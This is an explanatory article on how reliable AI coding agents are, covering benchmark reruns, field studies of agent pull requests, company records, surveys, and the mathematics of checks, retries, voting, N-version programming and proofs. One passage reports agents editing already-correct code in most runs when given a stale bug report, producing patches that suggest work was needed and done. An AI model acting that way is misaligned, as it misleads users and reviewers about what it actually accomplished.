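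Some of the tasks may also be faulty. Every model failed the same eight of the 50 on every run, and Mehta suggests that their descriptions point away from the real problem. But OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, which would be eight out of 50. Some of the "wrong" patches may therefore be correct solutions that the tests reject.

Mehta's figures for GPT-5 don't support his claim that for almost every task, either all five runs passed or none did. GPT-5 solved 31 of the 50 tasks at least once but passed only 111 of the 155 runs on those tasks, so at least 11 tasks must have had mixed results. On some other tasks, it failed silently and consistently.

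Two simple remedies had little effect. GPT-5's success rate was 44.4% without them, 46.0% when it was asked to explain the bug before editing, and 44.0% when it was asked to write a failing test first. In a separate experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The models should have changed nothing, but they edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. A submitted patch is therefore weak evidence that a problem existed, let alone that the agent solved it.

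Variation between runs is more useful than consistent failure if someone can recognise a correct result. With a reliable test to pick out correct results, rerunning DeepSWE-preview could solve some tasks it failed the first time, but rerunning doesn't help an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

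## Failures recorded in real software projects

Researchers can run the same task many times in an experiment and check each result, but an agent in a real project usually makes a change once, so nobody learns how a second attempt would have gone. Researchers can only observe whether developers accepted the change, fixed it later or removed it.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, where a contributor proposes a change in a pull request and the project's maintainers either merge it into the code or close it. If a merged change turns out badly, someone can revert (undo) it or merge a later fix. Many studies of agents' pull requests use the same dataset, AIDev, so their results are not independent. AIDev mostly covers five agents in the first seven months of 2025, so these results describe older agents than those available in late 2026.

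### Fixes after a merge

The most careful comparison is *Who Finishes the Job?* by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026). They followed merged pull requests in popular projects for 30 days and looked for later fixes that edited at least one of the same files. Because many such fixes repair something unrelated, they counted only those that repaired a problem the original change had introduced. They labelled a sample by hand and had a language model judge the rest. When one of them rechecked a sample, 90% of the fixes that the model had accepted had been counted correctly.

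Of 2,012 agent merges, 3.68% needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human merges from the same period, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Counting every later fix to the same file would have raised both rates about sixfold, to 20.9% for agents and 14.7% for humans. The true rates are probably higher than the verified ones, though, because the method misses fixes made after 30 days or only in other files.

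The study also found that, among agents' pull requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix after it was merged. The number of commits is a rough measure of a change's complexity.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or deleted lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people, but the rate of changes or deletions made to correct a problem was 49% higher for agents' lines. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Results varied greatly between projects, and agents' lines fared worse relative to people's in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

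### Results that favour agents

Other studies found that agents did as well as people or better. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. To find faulty commits, they searched the descriptions of later commits for words such as "bug" and "fix", then traced the repaired lines back to the commits that had introduced them. In each of four periods, agents' pull requests contained a faulty commit slightly less often than people's. The difference was statistically significant in only one period, and it was very small in that period too.

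*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes less than half as often in agents' patches as in people's. Such changes could break other code that relies on the old behaviour.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared how often merged changes were reverted within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot had rates close to the human rate.

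These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Kraishan counted any revert that touched the pull request's most-changed file, so some of the reverts probably undid other changes. The human pull requests came from 810 projects, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests did. Codex's low rate could therefore reflect less active projects or easier tasks.

| What the study counted | Agents | People | Study |
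|---|---|---|---|
| Merges that needed a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
| Merges followed by a revert within 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5%, depending on the agent | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Patches with a potential breaking change | 3.45% | 7.40% | *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* |

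### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 defensible ways. In almost all of these analyses, code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than people's code before anyone changed it, though the size of the difference depended on the method.

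When Rahman and colleagues treated every line of code as independent evidence, they found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. After they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only three analyses showed this difference, no more than would be expected by chance. Treating the lines as independent is the same mistake as counting repeated runs of one task as separate tasks.

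Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depends on how a program decides which commits are fixes. In their tests, keyword rules scored 0.38 for agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller used keyword rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and reported agreement of 0.94, but on only 100 commits that one author had labelled.

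This problem affects the comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues less because they had each possible fix checked against the original change. But their comparison is based on only 74 fixes to merged agent changes and 95 to human ones. Together, the studies suggest that merged changes by the agents of 2025 needed fixing about as often as people's, or somewhat more often.

### Changes that projects did not accept

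Studies of merged code leave out the changes that maintainers rejected. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), maintainers merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset that came from popular GitHub projects (those with over 100 stars). They merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to improve performance. Kraishan's figures imply a merge rate of about 76% for the human sample. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research showing that projects merge larger agent changes less often.

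Some pull requests are rejected for reasons other than a failure by the agent, such as duplicating other work or being abandoned by reviewers. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. If the same share applied to all the unmerged pull requests in AIDev, about 10% of all the pull requests agents submitted would be unmerged clear failures. That is more than twice the share of merged changes that needed a verified fix within a month.

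### Records inside Google

Companies can often identify AI-written code more reliably than outside researchers can. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis et al., 2026) uses records from Google's programming tools, which log whether a person or an AI produced each piece of code. The data cover April 2025 to April 2026 and include whole changes made by agents and short suggestions that programmers accepted.

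AI-written C++ changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the change. After submission, however, engineers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Tran and colleagues conclude that automatic checks and reviewers catch most of the serious errors.

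These ratios are not adjusted for the size of each change. The median AI-written change affected 89 lines and the median human-written one 33, so a lower revert rate per change is a good result for the AI. But Tran and colleagues give no absolute rates, and revert counts do not capture harm that develops more slowly. Over the year, processing time grew about 5% more for mostly AI-written functions than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

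### Teams that use more AI

DORA's surveys compare whole teams instead of individual changes. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability among about 3,000 respondents, according to TechTarget. In 2025, with nearly 5,000 respondents, Google Cloud reported that the relationship was still negative. DORA used a different statistical scale that year, so the two results cannot be compared to determine whether the relationship had weakened.

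Delivery stability covers more than the change failure rate, which is the share of released changes that need a remedy. In 2024, DORA added a second measure, the share of releases that are unplanned responses to problems in production (RedMonk, 2025). The 7.2% figure is therefore not a rise in the change failure rate. The surveys also do not prove that AI caused the difference, because teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways.

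According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), DORA's 2026 report on the return on AI investment includes a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption. This increase of one failed change per hundred is modeled rather than measured.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* found a far larger effect. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed two years of data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. The blog post attributes almost the same figure to DORA, but it probably comes from the Faros data.

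*AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, a repost of Faros's text, presents this as a tripling of the probability that a change causes an incident. It then explains that the figure is a ratio, not a probability, because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and some incidents do not trace to a specific pull request.

Other figures from Faros suggest a smaller change. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports 54% more bugs and 16.2% more merged pull requests per developer, which implies that bugs per pull request rose by only about a third. The difference may be because each bug became more likely to cause an incident, or because teams recorded incidents more thoroughly.

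Data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests, suggest that results from early 2026 may already be out of date. By August, the success rate of these checks on projects' main code had recovered from a five-year low, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026). The data do not separate agents' changes from people's.

### A survey of outages

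In October 2026, several news sites reported that four in five engineering leaders had seen an outage or other incident linked to AI. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the figure comes from one survey, which the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out for Undo, a company that sells debugging software. In July and August, Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases.

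According to the paraphrase in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), 81% of respondents said their organisation had suffered an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. More than nine in ten had seen code reach production with serious defects, inefficiencies or faults that tests had missed.

Both headlines overstate the survey's findings. The survey recorded what leaders believed had caused incidents, and "linked to" could cover anything from a faulty AI-written change to bad advice from a chatbot. The reported results also lack a comparable figure for incidents linked to human-written code.

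Even if every answer is correct, 81% is the share of organisations with at least one incident, which depends heavily on how many changes each one makes. If each change has a probability f of causing an incident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident in n changes is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

The next table shows the failure rates that would produce the survey's 81%, assuming for simplicity that all the organisations are alike.

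| AI-written changes per organisation in six months | Failure rate per change |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.017% |
| 100,000 | 0.0017% |

The same survey result is consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Human programmers would also do badly on this measure. A team whose changes fail 5% of the time, which is good by DORA's standards, has an 81% chance of at least one failure in about 33 changes.

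### The DynamoDB outage

A company's use of AI is not enough evidence that AI caused an outage there. In October 2025, Amazon's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region for nearly three hours, and the effects disrupted many websites and apps for much longer. Amazon attributed the outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. The fault was in conventional automation that maintained the list of network addresses other programs used to reach DynamoDB.

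One process was unusually slow to apply an old version of the list. While it was running, a second process applied a newer version and started deleting outdated ones. The slow process then overwrote the new list with its old one, and the second process deleted that too, leaving no addresses. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to restore the list by hand.

To blame AI for an outage like this, investigators would have to find the faulty code and show that an AI wrote it. Just finding the code can be difficult. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day, and it considers only outages that the company could trace to a specific change. The timing of an outage is a poor clue, because a race condition can exist for years before it causes a failure and may be older than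 the company's use of AI.

One outage traced to AI-written code would not show that such code is less reliable than code written by people. At Google, AI wrote about 69% of new code with known authorship in March 2026. If AI and people wrote equally reliable code, about 69% of the faults in that code would still be in the parts AI wrote.

### Biases in field data

People tend to give agents easier work first, which makes agents look more reliable than they would on a typical mix of tasks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined work. Suppose agents and people both fail on 1% of easy changes and 5% of hard ones. If 80% of the agents' changes are easy but only 40% of the people's are, the agents' failure rate is 1.8% and the people's is 3.4%, even though they are equally reliable on changes of the same difficulty. As users hand over harder work, the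 agents' recorded failure rate could rise even while the agents improve.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out low-risk changes by people and by AI, checks them automatically and merges many of them without human review. Compared with other changes, those that went through the system caused production incidents a fiftieth as often, and engineers reverted them a third as often. Much of that difference probably comes from selecting safe changes.

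Review and testing remove failures before anyone counts them, so reverts and later fixes understate how often an agent writes wrong code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined about 105 episodes of code writing in a project written entirely by AI. Tests exposed 15 problems that the AI corrected before saving its work to the project's history, so the history contains no record of them. Eight were mistakes in the tests, four were mistakes in the program, and three were tests that the AI had not updated. People also correct early mistakes without leaving a record, so it is unclear how this affects comparisons between agents and people.

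A rising volume of code changes makes AI look worse in raw counts of incidents. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year. If the failure rate per change had stayed constant, failures per developer would also have risen by 51%. Dividing by the number of changes removes this effect, but the average change by a person at Meta also more than doubled in length, which left more room for mistakes in each one.

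Higher volume can also cause real failures by overloading reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company where pull requests per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, and found that reviewers could not keep up with the demand.

Unnoticed faults make every recorded rate too low. A study that follows changes for 30 or 90 days will miss most faults that rarely cause a failure, such as the faults in IBM's systems that would each cause one about once in 5,000 years. The undercount may be larger for AI-written code if that code is harder to understand. According to *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), adopting agents raised the complexity of projects' code by about 39% and the number of warnings from automatic code checkers by about 18%.

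Counting only bug fixes made by people can also hide faults in agents' code, because agents often repair their own code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at such fixes and checked who had last changed the same file. Claude Code had made the last change only 0.33 times as often as its share of the project's commits would predict, which seems to show that its code is much less faulty than people's. But in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, people made only 27% of the fixes to agents' merges, compared with 89% of the fixes to human ones. With those shares, an agent whose code was as faulty as people's would score about 0.3 in a project where it wrote little of the code.

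Some of the code that these studies count as human was probably written with AI. Xia and Miller note that they cannot detect suggestions accepted in an editor or code pasted from a chatbot. This mislabeling makes the two groups look more alike, so the real difference between AI-written and human-written code could be larger than the measured one, whichever group does worse.

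## What checking, retrying and voting do to the failure rate

Google's records of AI-written code suggest that automatic checks and reviewers can remove many failures before they reach users. A model combined with these checks can therefore be much more reliable than the model alone. The improvement depends on how many mistakes the checks miss, and on whether those are the kinds the model tends to make.

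### What a check does

Suppose an agent fails a share f of its tasks. A check, such as a set of tests or a reviewer, catches a share d of the failures and wrongly rejects a share r of the good results. Then:

share of accepted results that are wrong = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 20% of them. A check catches 90% of the 200 failures, so 20 get through. It also rejects 5% of the 800 good results, which leaves 760. The user receives 780 results, of which 20 (2.6%) are wrong. The other 220 tasks end in a rejection, which is inconvenient but visible to the user.

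The table shows how the result depends on the check, if it always rejects 5% of good results.

| Failures the check catches | Wrong results accepted, if the agent fails 20% | If the agent fails 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 0.55% |
| 99% | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.006% |

If an agent fails 5% of the time and a check catches half its failures, it gives about as many wrong results as an agent that fails 20% of the time with a check that catches 90%. Once the check is good, cutting the failures it misses tenfold cuts wrong results nearly tenfold. To reduce wrong results from 2.6% to 0.1% with the weaker agent, the check has to catch about 99.6% of failures.

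It is hard to show that a check is that good. By the rule of three, it would have to catch all of nearly 800 known failures. An agent that fails 20% of the time would need to attempt about 4,000 tasks to produce that many failures, and identifying them all would require an even better check. The tests that come with ordinary projects are unlikely to be this good, since even benchmark graders accept some wrong patches.

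The check also has to run on the code that the user receives. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) separates two questions that can be confused when a check passes: whether it ran properly on the intended version, and whether it can distinguish good work from bad. She recommends tying each result to one exact version of the code. If an agent tidies up its code after the tests pass, the earlier result no longer applies.

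### Retrying after a rejection

The obvious response to a rejection is to let the agent try again. Whether this is safe depends on whether the agent fails 20% of its runs at random, like agent B in the earlier example, or always fails the same 20% of tasks, like agent A. The next table applies the same check as before to both agents and assumes that each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing.

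| Attempts allowed | Agent A: wrong results accepted | Agent A: tasks with no result | Agent B: wrong results accepted | Agent B: tasks with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 22% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 15% | 2.6% | 1% |
| 10 | 14% | 7% | 2.6% | Almost none |

Retrying works well for agent B. With retries, the agent delivers a result for nearly every task, and the share of wrong results stays at 2.6%. For agent A, each retry on an impossible task is another chance for a wrong result to pass the check. With unlimited retries, every impossible task eventually produces a wrong result that passes, and the failure rate returns to 20%.

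A task that has failed the check several times is therefore better sent to a person than back to the agent. The risk of accepting wrong code is smaller if the agent repeats exactly the same mistake and the check is a fixed set of tests, because the tests will reject that mistake every time.

A check that gives a score can also be used to choose between attempts. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the best rule-abiding program out of three typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt.

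### Voting

When there is no good check, a system can compare several attempts and take the majority answer. If agent B answers a yes-or-no question three times, voting raises its success rate from 80% to 89.6%. But an agent that is right only 40% of the time falls to 35.2%, because the majority is usually wrong.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that as the number of independent votes grows, the vote settles on the right answer only for tasks where that answer is more likely than any single wrong one. With two possible answers, the right one has to be chosen more than half the time. The paper also shows that voting on two-answer questions can't change the average success rate by more than twice the within-task variance. For agent A, that variance is zero, so voting doesn't change its average success rate.

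Programs are hard to vote on because two correct ones rarely have the same text, so correct solutions split the vote and a wrong one can win. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts raised the success rate on MBPP, the set of basic Python problems, by only 2 points. One way around this problem is to run the programs and vote on their outputs.

### A million steps without an error

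Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that leading models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, when they tried to solve the whole puzzle in one go.

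Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. In a trial, it got 0.22% of the sampled moves wrong. At that rate, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about 2,300 mistakes.

For each move, the system therefore collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the chance that a lead of k votes picks the right one is:

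1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

| Lead required | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 455 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 98.9% |

The system made no mistakes in the whole solution. Before the run, the researchers estimated the cost of using several models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports estimates of about $3,500 for GPT-4.1 mini and about $9,400 for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was slightly more accurate, with an error rate of 0.18%.

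The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need few extra votes per move. But the work must be split into single moves, because two calls that each had to produce many moves would rarely agree on the whole sequence. By the paper's formula, giving each call 1,000 moves would cost about six times as much, and giving it 5,000 would cost about 40,000 times as much.

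The formula also assumes that errors on the same move are independent, which was not quite true. The first two answers were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. The system reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

One move still took 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in both published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one.

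The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The steps were tiny and similar, the prompt supplied the strategy, and a few lines of text contained everything the model needed to know. Each position also had only one correct next move, so the system could count votes by looking for identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle.

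Programming has few of these advantages. Someone has to work out the steps, there are many correct ways to write each one, and a decision in one file can depend on thousands of lines elsewhere. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from coming up with one, and their main result covers only carrying it out. In a preliminary experiment, they had models split up the work themselves, and the system solved every five-digit multiplication problem it was given. It is still unclear how much of ordinary programming could be divided this way.

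### Programs that fail together

Long before language models, engineers had separate teams write programs from the same specification, then took a vote among the programs' outputs. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the programs fail independently, and a 1986 experiment tested whether they do.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked alone, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

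Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student wrote a faulty check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They measured the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but handled only one of the two cases. In one pair of programs with this fault, the first failed on every input that the second failed on.

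Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper claimed only that voting can look far more reliable than it is when calculations assume the versions fail independently, not that voting is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They combined five harnesses and 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the 200 tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected.

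Voting still reduced the average failure rate from 387 inputs per million for a single program to 131 per million for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been below one per million.

Groups of three were usually either very reliable or no better than one program, which the average does not show. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 68% never failed, and the rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, slightly more than a single program did. The users of a bad group would have had no warning, because the majority agreed on the wrong result.

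Using different programming languages does not guarantee different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) counted 426 shared failures among the agents' programs in Pascal, 424 among those in Python and 424 among those in Rust.

The two research teams used essentially the same specification but explain the shared faults differently. Ron and colleagues trace many of the faults to hard or ambiguous passages in it. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic. Both could be right, since a passage can be clear to an expert and still mislead many of the people or models working from it. The experiments cover only one fairly small program, so the size of the effect may differ for other programs.

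### Models that make the same mistake

Studies have also found shared errors outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

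Choosing among several models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 18 models tested failed the same five of 63 hard competition programming problems, or 7.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 17.6%). A perfect method of choosing among their answers could therefore have solved at most 92.1% of the problems, compared with 82.5% for the best single model.

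A set of 330 mathematics problems included 17 that all 67 models failed. This was about 2.5 times as many as Chen predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. Measuring pairs is therefore not enough to show how well a large group of models protects against failure.

Voting can also make results worse when the models differ in ability. On one set of hard questions, Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models, and the majority vote scored on average 10 points lower than the best model in the group, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. In one comparison of models that were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. Using different models makes the errors somewhat more independent, but much less than one would expect from the number of models.

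Many teams use one model to check another's code, but a model that misunderstands a task in the same way as the model that wrote the code will approve the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models.

A second reviewer helps much less if it misses many of the same failures as the first. Suppose that two reviewers check the work of the agent that fails 20% of its tasks, and that each catches 90% of the failures and rejects 5% of the good results. With only one reviewer, 2.6% of the accepted results are wrong. Requiring both to accept a result cuts this to 0.3% if they work independently, but only to 1.4% if half of the failures that each reviewer misses are ones that neither can detect. Running the code is a useful second check because the result does not depend on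 anyone's reading of the code, although the tests still do.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification uses a proof, which can cover all of a program's inputs, whereas a test tries only some of them. Someone first writes a specification, an exact logical statement of what the program must do. The agent then supplies a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a conventional program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof.

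The checker accepts only valid proofs, regardless of who wrote them. Unless the checker itself has a fault, it rejects every program that breaks the specification, so even agent A can safely retry without limit. However, it also rejects correct programs for which the agent can't find a proof.

A program can provably meet its specification and still fail to do what the user wanted. Suppose the specification says only that a sorting program must return a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an agent could prove it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the proof would not show that the user wanted the largest number first.

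If 2% of specifications fail to state what the user wanted, about 2% of the proved programs could be wrong even if every proof is valid. The risk is greater if the agent also writes the specification, because one misreading of the request can then affect both the specification and the program. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, proof would have exposed the missing straight-line case if the formal specification had covered both angles, but it could not have settled what an ambiguous passage meant.

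A proof also doesn't rule out errors in the parts of a system that it leaves out, such as the part of the CompCert compiler where Csmith found bugs.

People can test a specification before relying on it by trying examples with known answers. For the input 3, 1, 2, the first sorting specification accepts an empty list, so it must be missing a requirement. Such examples catch only the gaps people think to look for, so someone who knows what the program is for still has to read the specification.

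## Comparing language models with compilers, other tools and human programmers

A compiler also works from an exact statement of what a program must do, and programmers almost never read the machine code it produces. People disagree about whether coding agents will ever earn the same trust, and both sides cite compilers. At a conference of AI engineers in New York, an employee of Trail of Bits kept hearing that developers would soon stop looking at code. The argument was that today's sceptics are repeating the mistake of some programmers who resisted C because it gave them less control than assembly language. Tomassetti (2026), in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, uses the comparison to argue for caution.

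### The case for the compiler as a yardstick

Compilers and language-model agents both turn a description of what someone wants into more detailed instructions that a computer can run. Tomassetti, who builds programming languages and tools for them, remembers when programmers still had reason to suspect the compiler. The fault was in their own code about 99% of the time, but he recalls a Microsoft compiler that mishandled variables declared in loops. Language models remind him of that period because nobody can rely on their output without checking it.

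Tomassetti's main concern is the effort of checking. In his example, a system keeps many syntax trees (structured representations of source code) in memory, and he asks an agent to keep only the 100 most used and move the rest to disk. The request takes a few sentences, but the agent can produce thousands of lines of code. Someone then has to check whether the trees stay intact when saved and reloaded, and whether the change reduced overall resource use or only shifted it elsewhere. He uses the term "review cliff" for the point at which an agent produces code faster than a person can responsibly understand it.

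Better reliability saves only a modest amount of time until the failure rate is low enough for people to stop checking. In an invented example, a change takes an hour by hand. With an agent, it takes 5 minutes to request and 20 minutes to review. One change in 20 still goes wrong and takes two hours to repair, which adds an average of 6 minutes per change. The total is 31 minutes, about half the original time. Halving the failure rate would save another 3 minutes, while making review unnecessary would save 20.

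Even if language models wrote code that needed no review, most of a project's work would remain. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a blog post by a web developer, cites a guideline from the software engineer Fred Brooks that coding takes only one-sixth of the time spent on a software task. If coding took no time, the task would be finished only 1.2 times as fast. The guideline is decades old, though, and agents now do some of the other work, such as testing.

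### Where the comparison breaks down

The rules of a programming language determine what most programs mean, so engineers can usually tell whether a compiler has made a mistake. Requests in English are rarely so clear. Trail of Bits gives the example of "fix the authentication bug", which leaves unspecified what the bug is, what would count as fixing it and which security properties must stay the same. An agent that chooses a reasonable interpretation may still deliver something the user didn't want, a failure compilers avoid because they don't accept such requests.

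Compilers have a similar weakness when a language can't express what the programmer needs. Cryptographic code, for example, should take the same time for every input, because an attacker can use timing differences to work out a password. Most languages have no way to state this requirement, so a compiler can break it even when it correctly translates everything the language does specify. Until recently, programmers had to write such code in assembly language to be safe. Trail of Bits has now extended LLVM so that programmers can instruct the compiler to preserve the timing.

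Trail of Bits also stresses that compilers are deterministic, meaning the same input gives the same output. Determinism makes mistakes easier to remove, but it doesn't prevent them. An agent with perfectly repeatable output could still misread the request every time. Tomassetti contrasts agents with conventional code generators, which produce code from a formal model. As with a compiler, an engineer can fix a faulty generator once for everyone, while correcting an agent's patch fixes only that patch.

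The comparison also leaves out how much more an agent does, since it has to find the cause of a problem and decide what to change, which is a programmer's job. Trail of Bits recommends treating an agent's output like code from a junior developer who is new to the project. By that standard, needing review is normal, since many teams review everyone's changes.

Comparing agents with human programmers is therefore better for deciding who should do a job. A comparison with compilers is more useful for deciding whether someone needs to check the result, since an agent could outperform most programmers and still need checking.

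Tomassetti suggests a way to get some of a compiler's reliability. A person and a model would write a short description in a domain-specific language, a small formal language designed for one kind of problem. The person would review the description, and a conventional generator would turn it into code. The model could then make mistakes only in a text short enough to read carefully, but someone would first have to design a suitable language.

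### How often skilled people succeed

Trail of Bits judged that models were "not even close" to a human error rate. The studies of merged code suggest a much smaller gap, even for the agents of 2025, but they cover only changes that had passed review. METR made a more direct comparison by giving people and agents the same tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of METR's original paper, reports the human results. On questions that take up to 30 seconds, such as which of four files probably contains a password, METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%). The true rate was probably lower, because METR had dropped five draft questions that more than one person failed, and people could keep guessing on some of the others. On tasks lasting from a minute to many hours, contractors succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts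 (62%). Their success rate on the longest tasks was often below 50%. A logistic curve fitted to the human results has a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half.

The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these results should change how people judge progress. Human success also falls as tasks get longer, so it makes little sense to call a model worse than humans just because it fails half of all long tasks. The post instead looks for the task length at which the human and model success curves cross. The next table shows the fitted success rates, calculated from the post's figures.

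| Task length | METR's human testers | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% | 33% |

GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. Across successive models, this crossover length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, doubled every 6.8 months. The post also extends the human curve to one-month tasks, which gives a human success rate of about 3%. That figure appears to count every hour of a calendar month, or 730 hours. For a working month of 167 hours, the same curve gives about 7%, though METR tested nobody on tasks close to that length.

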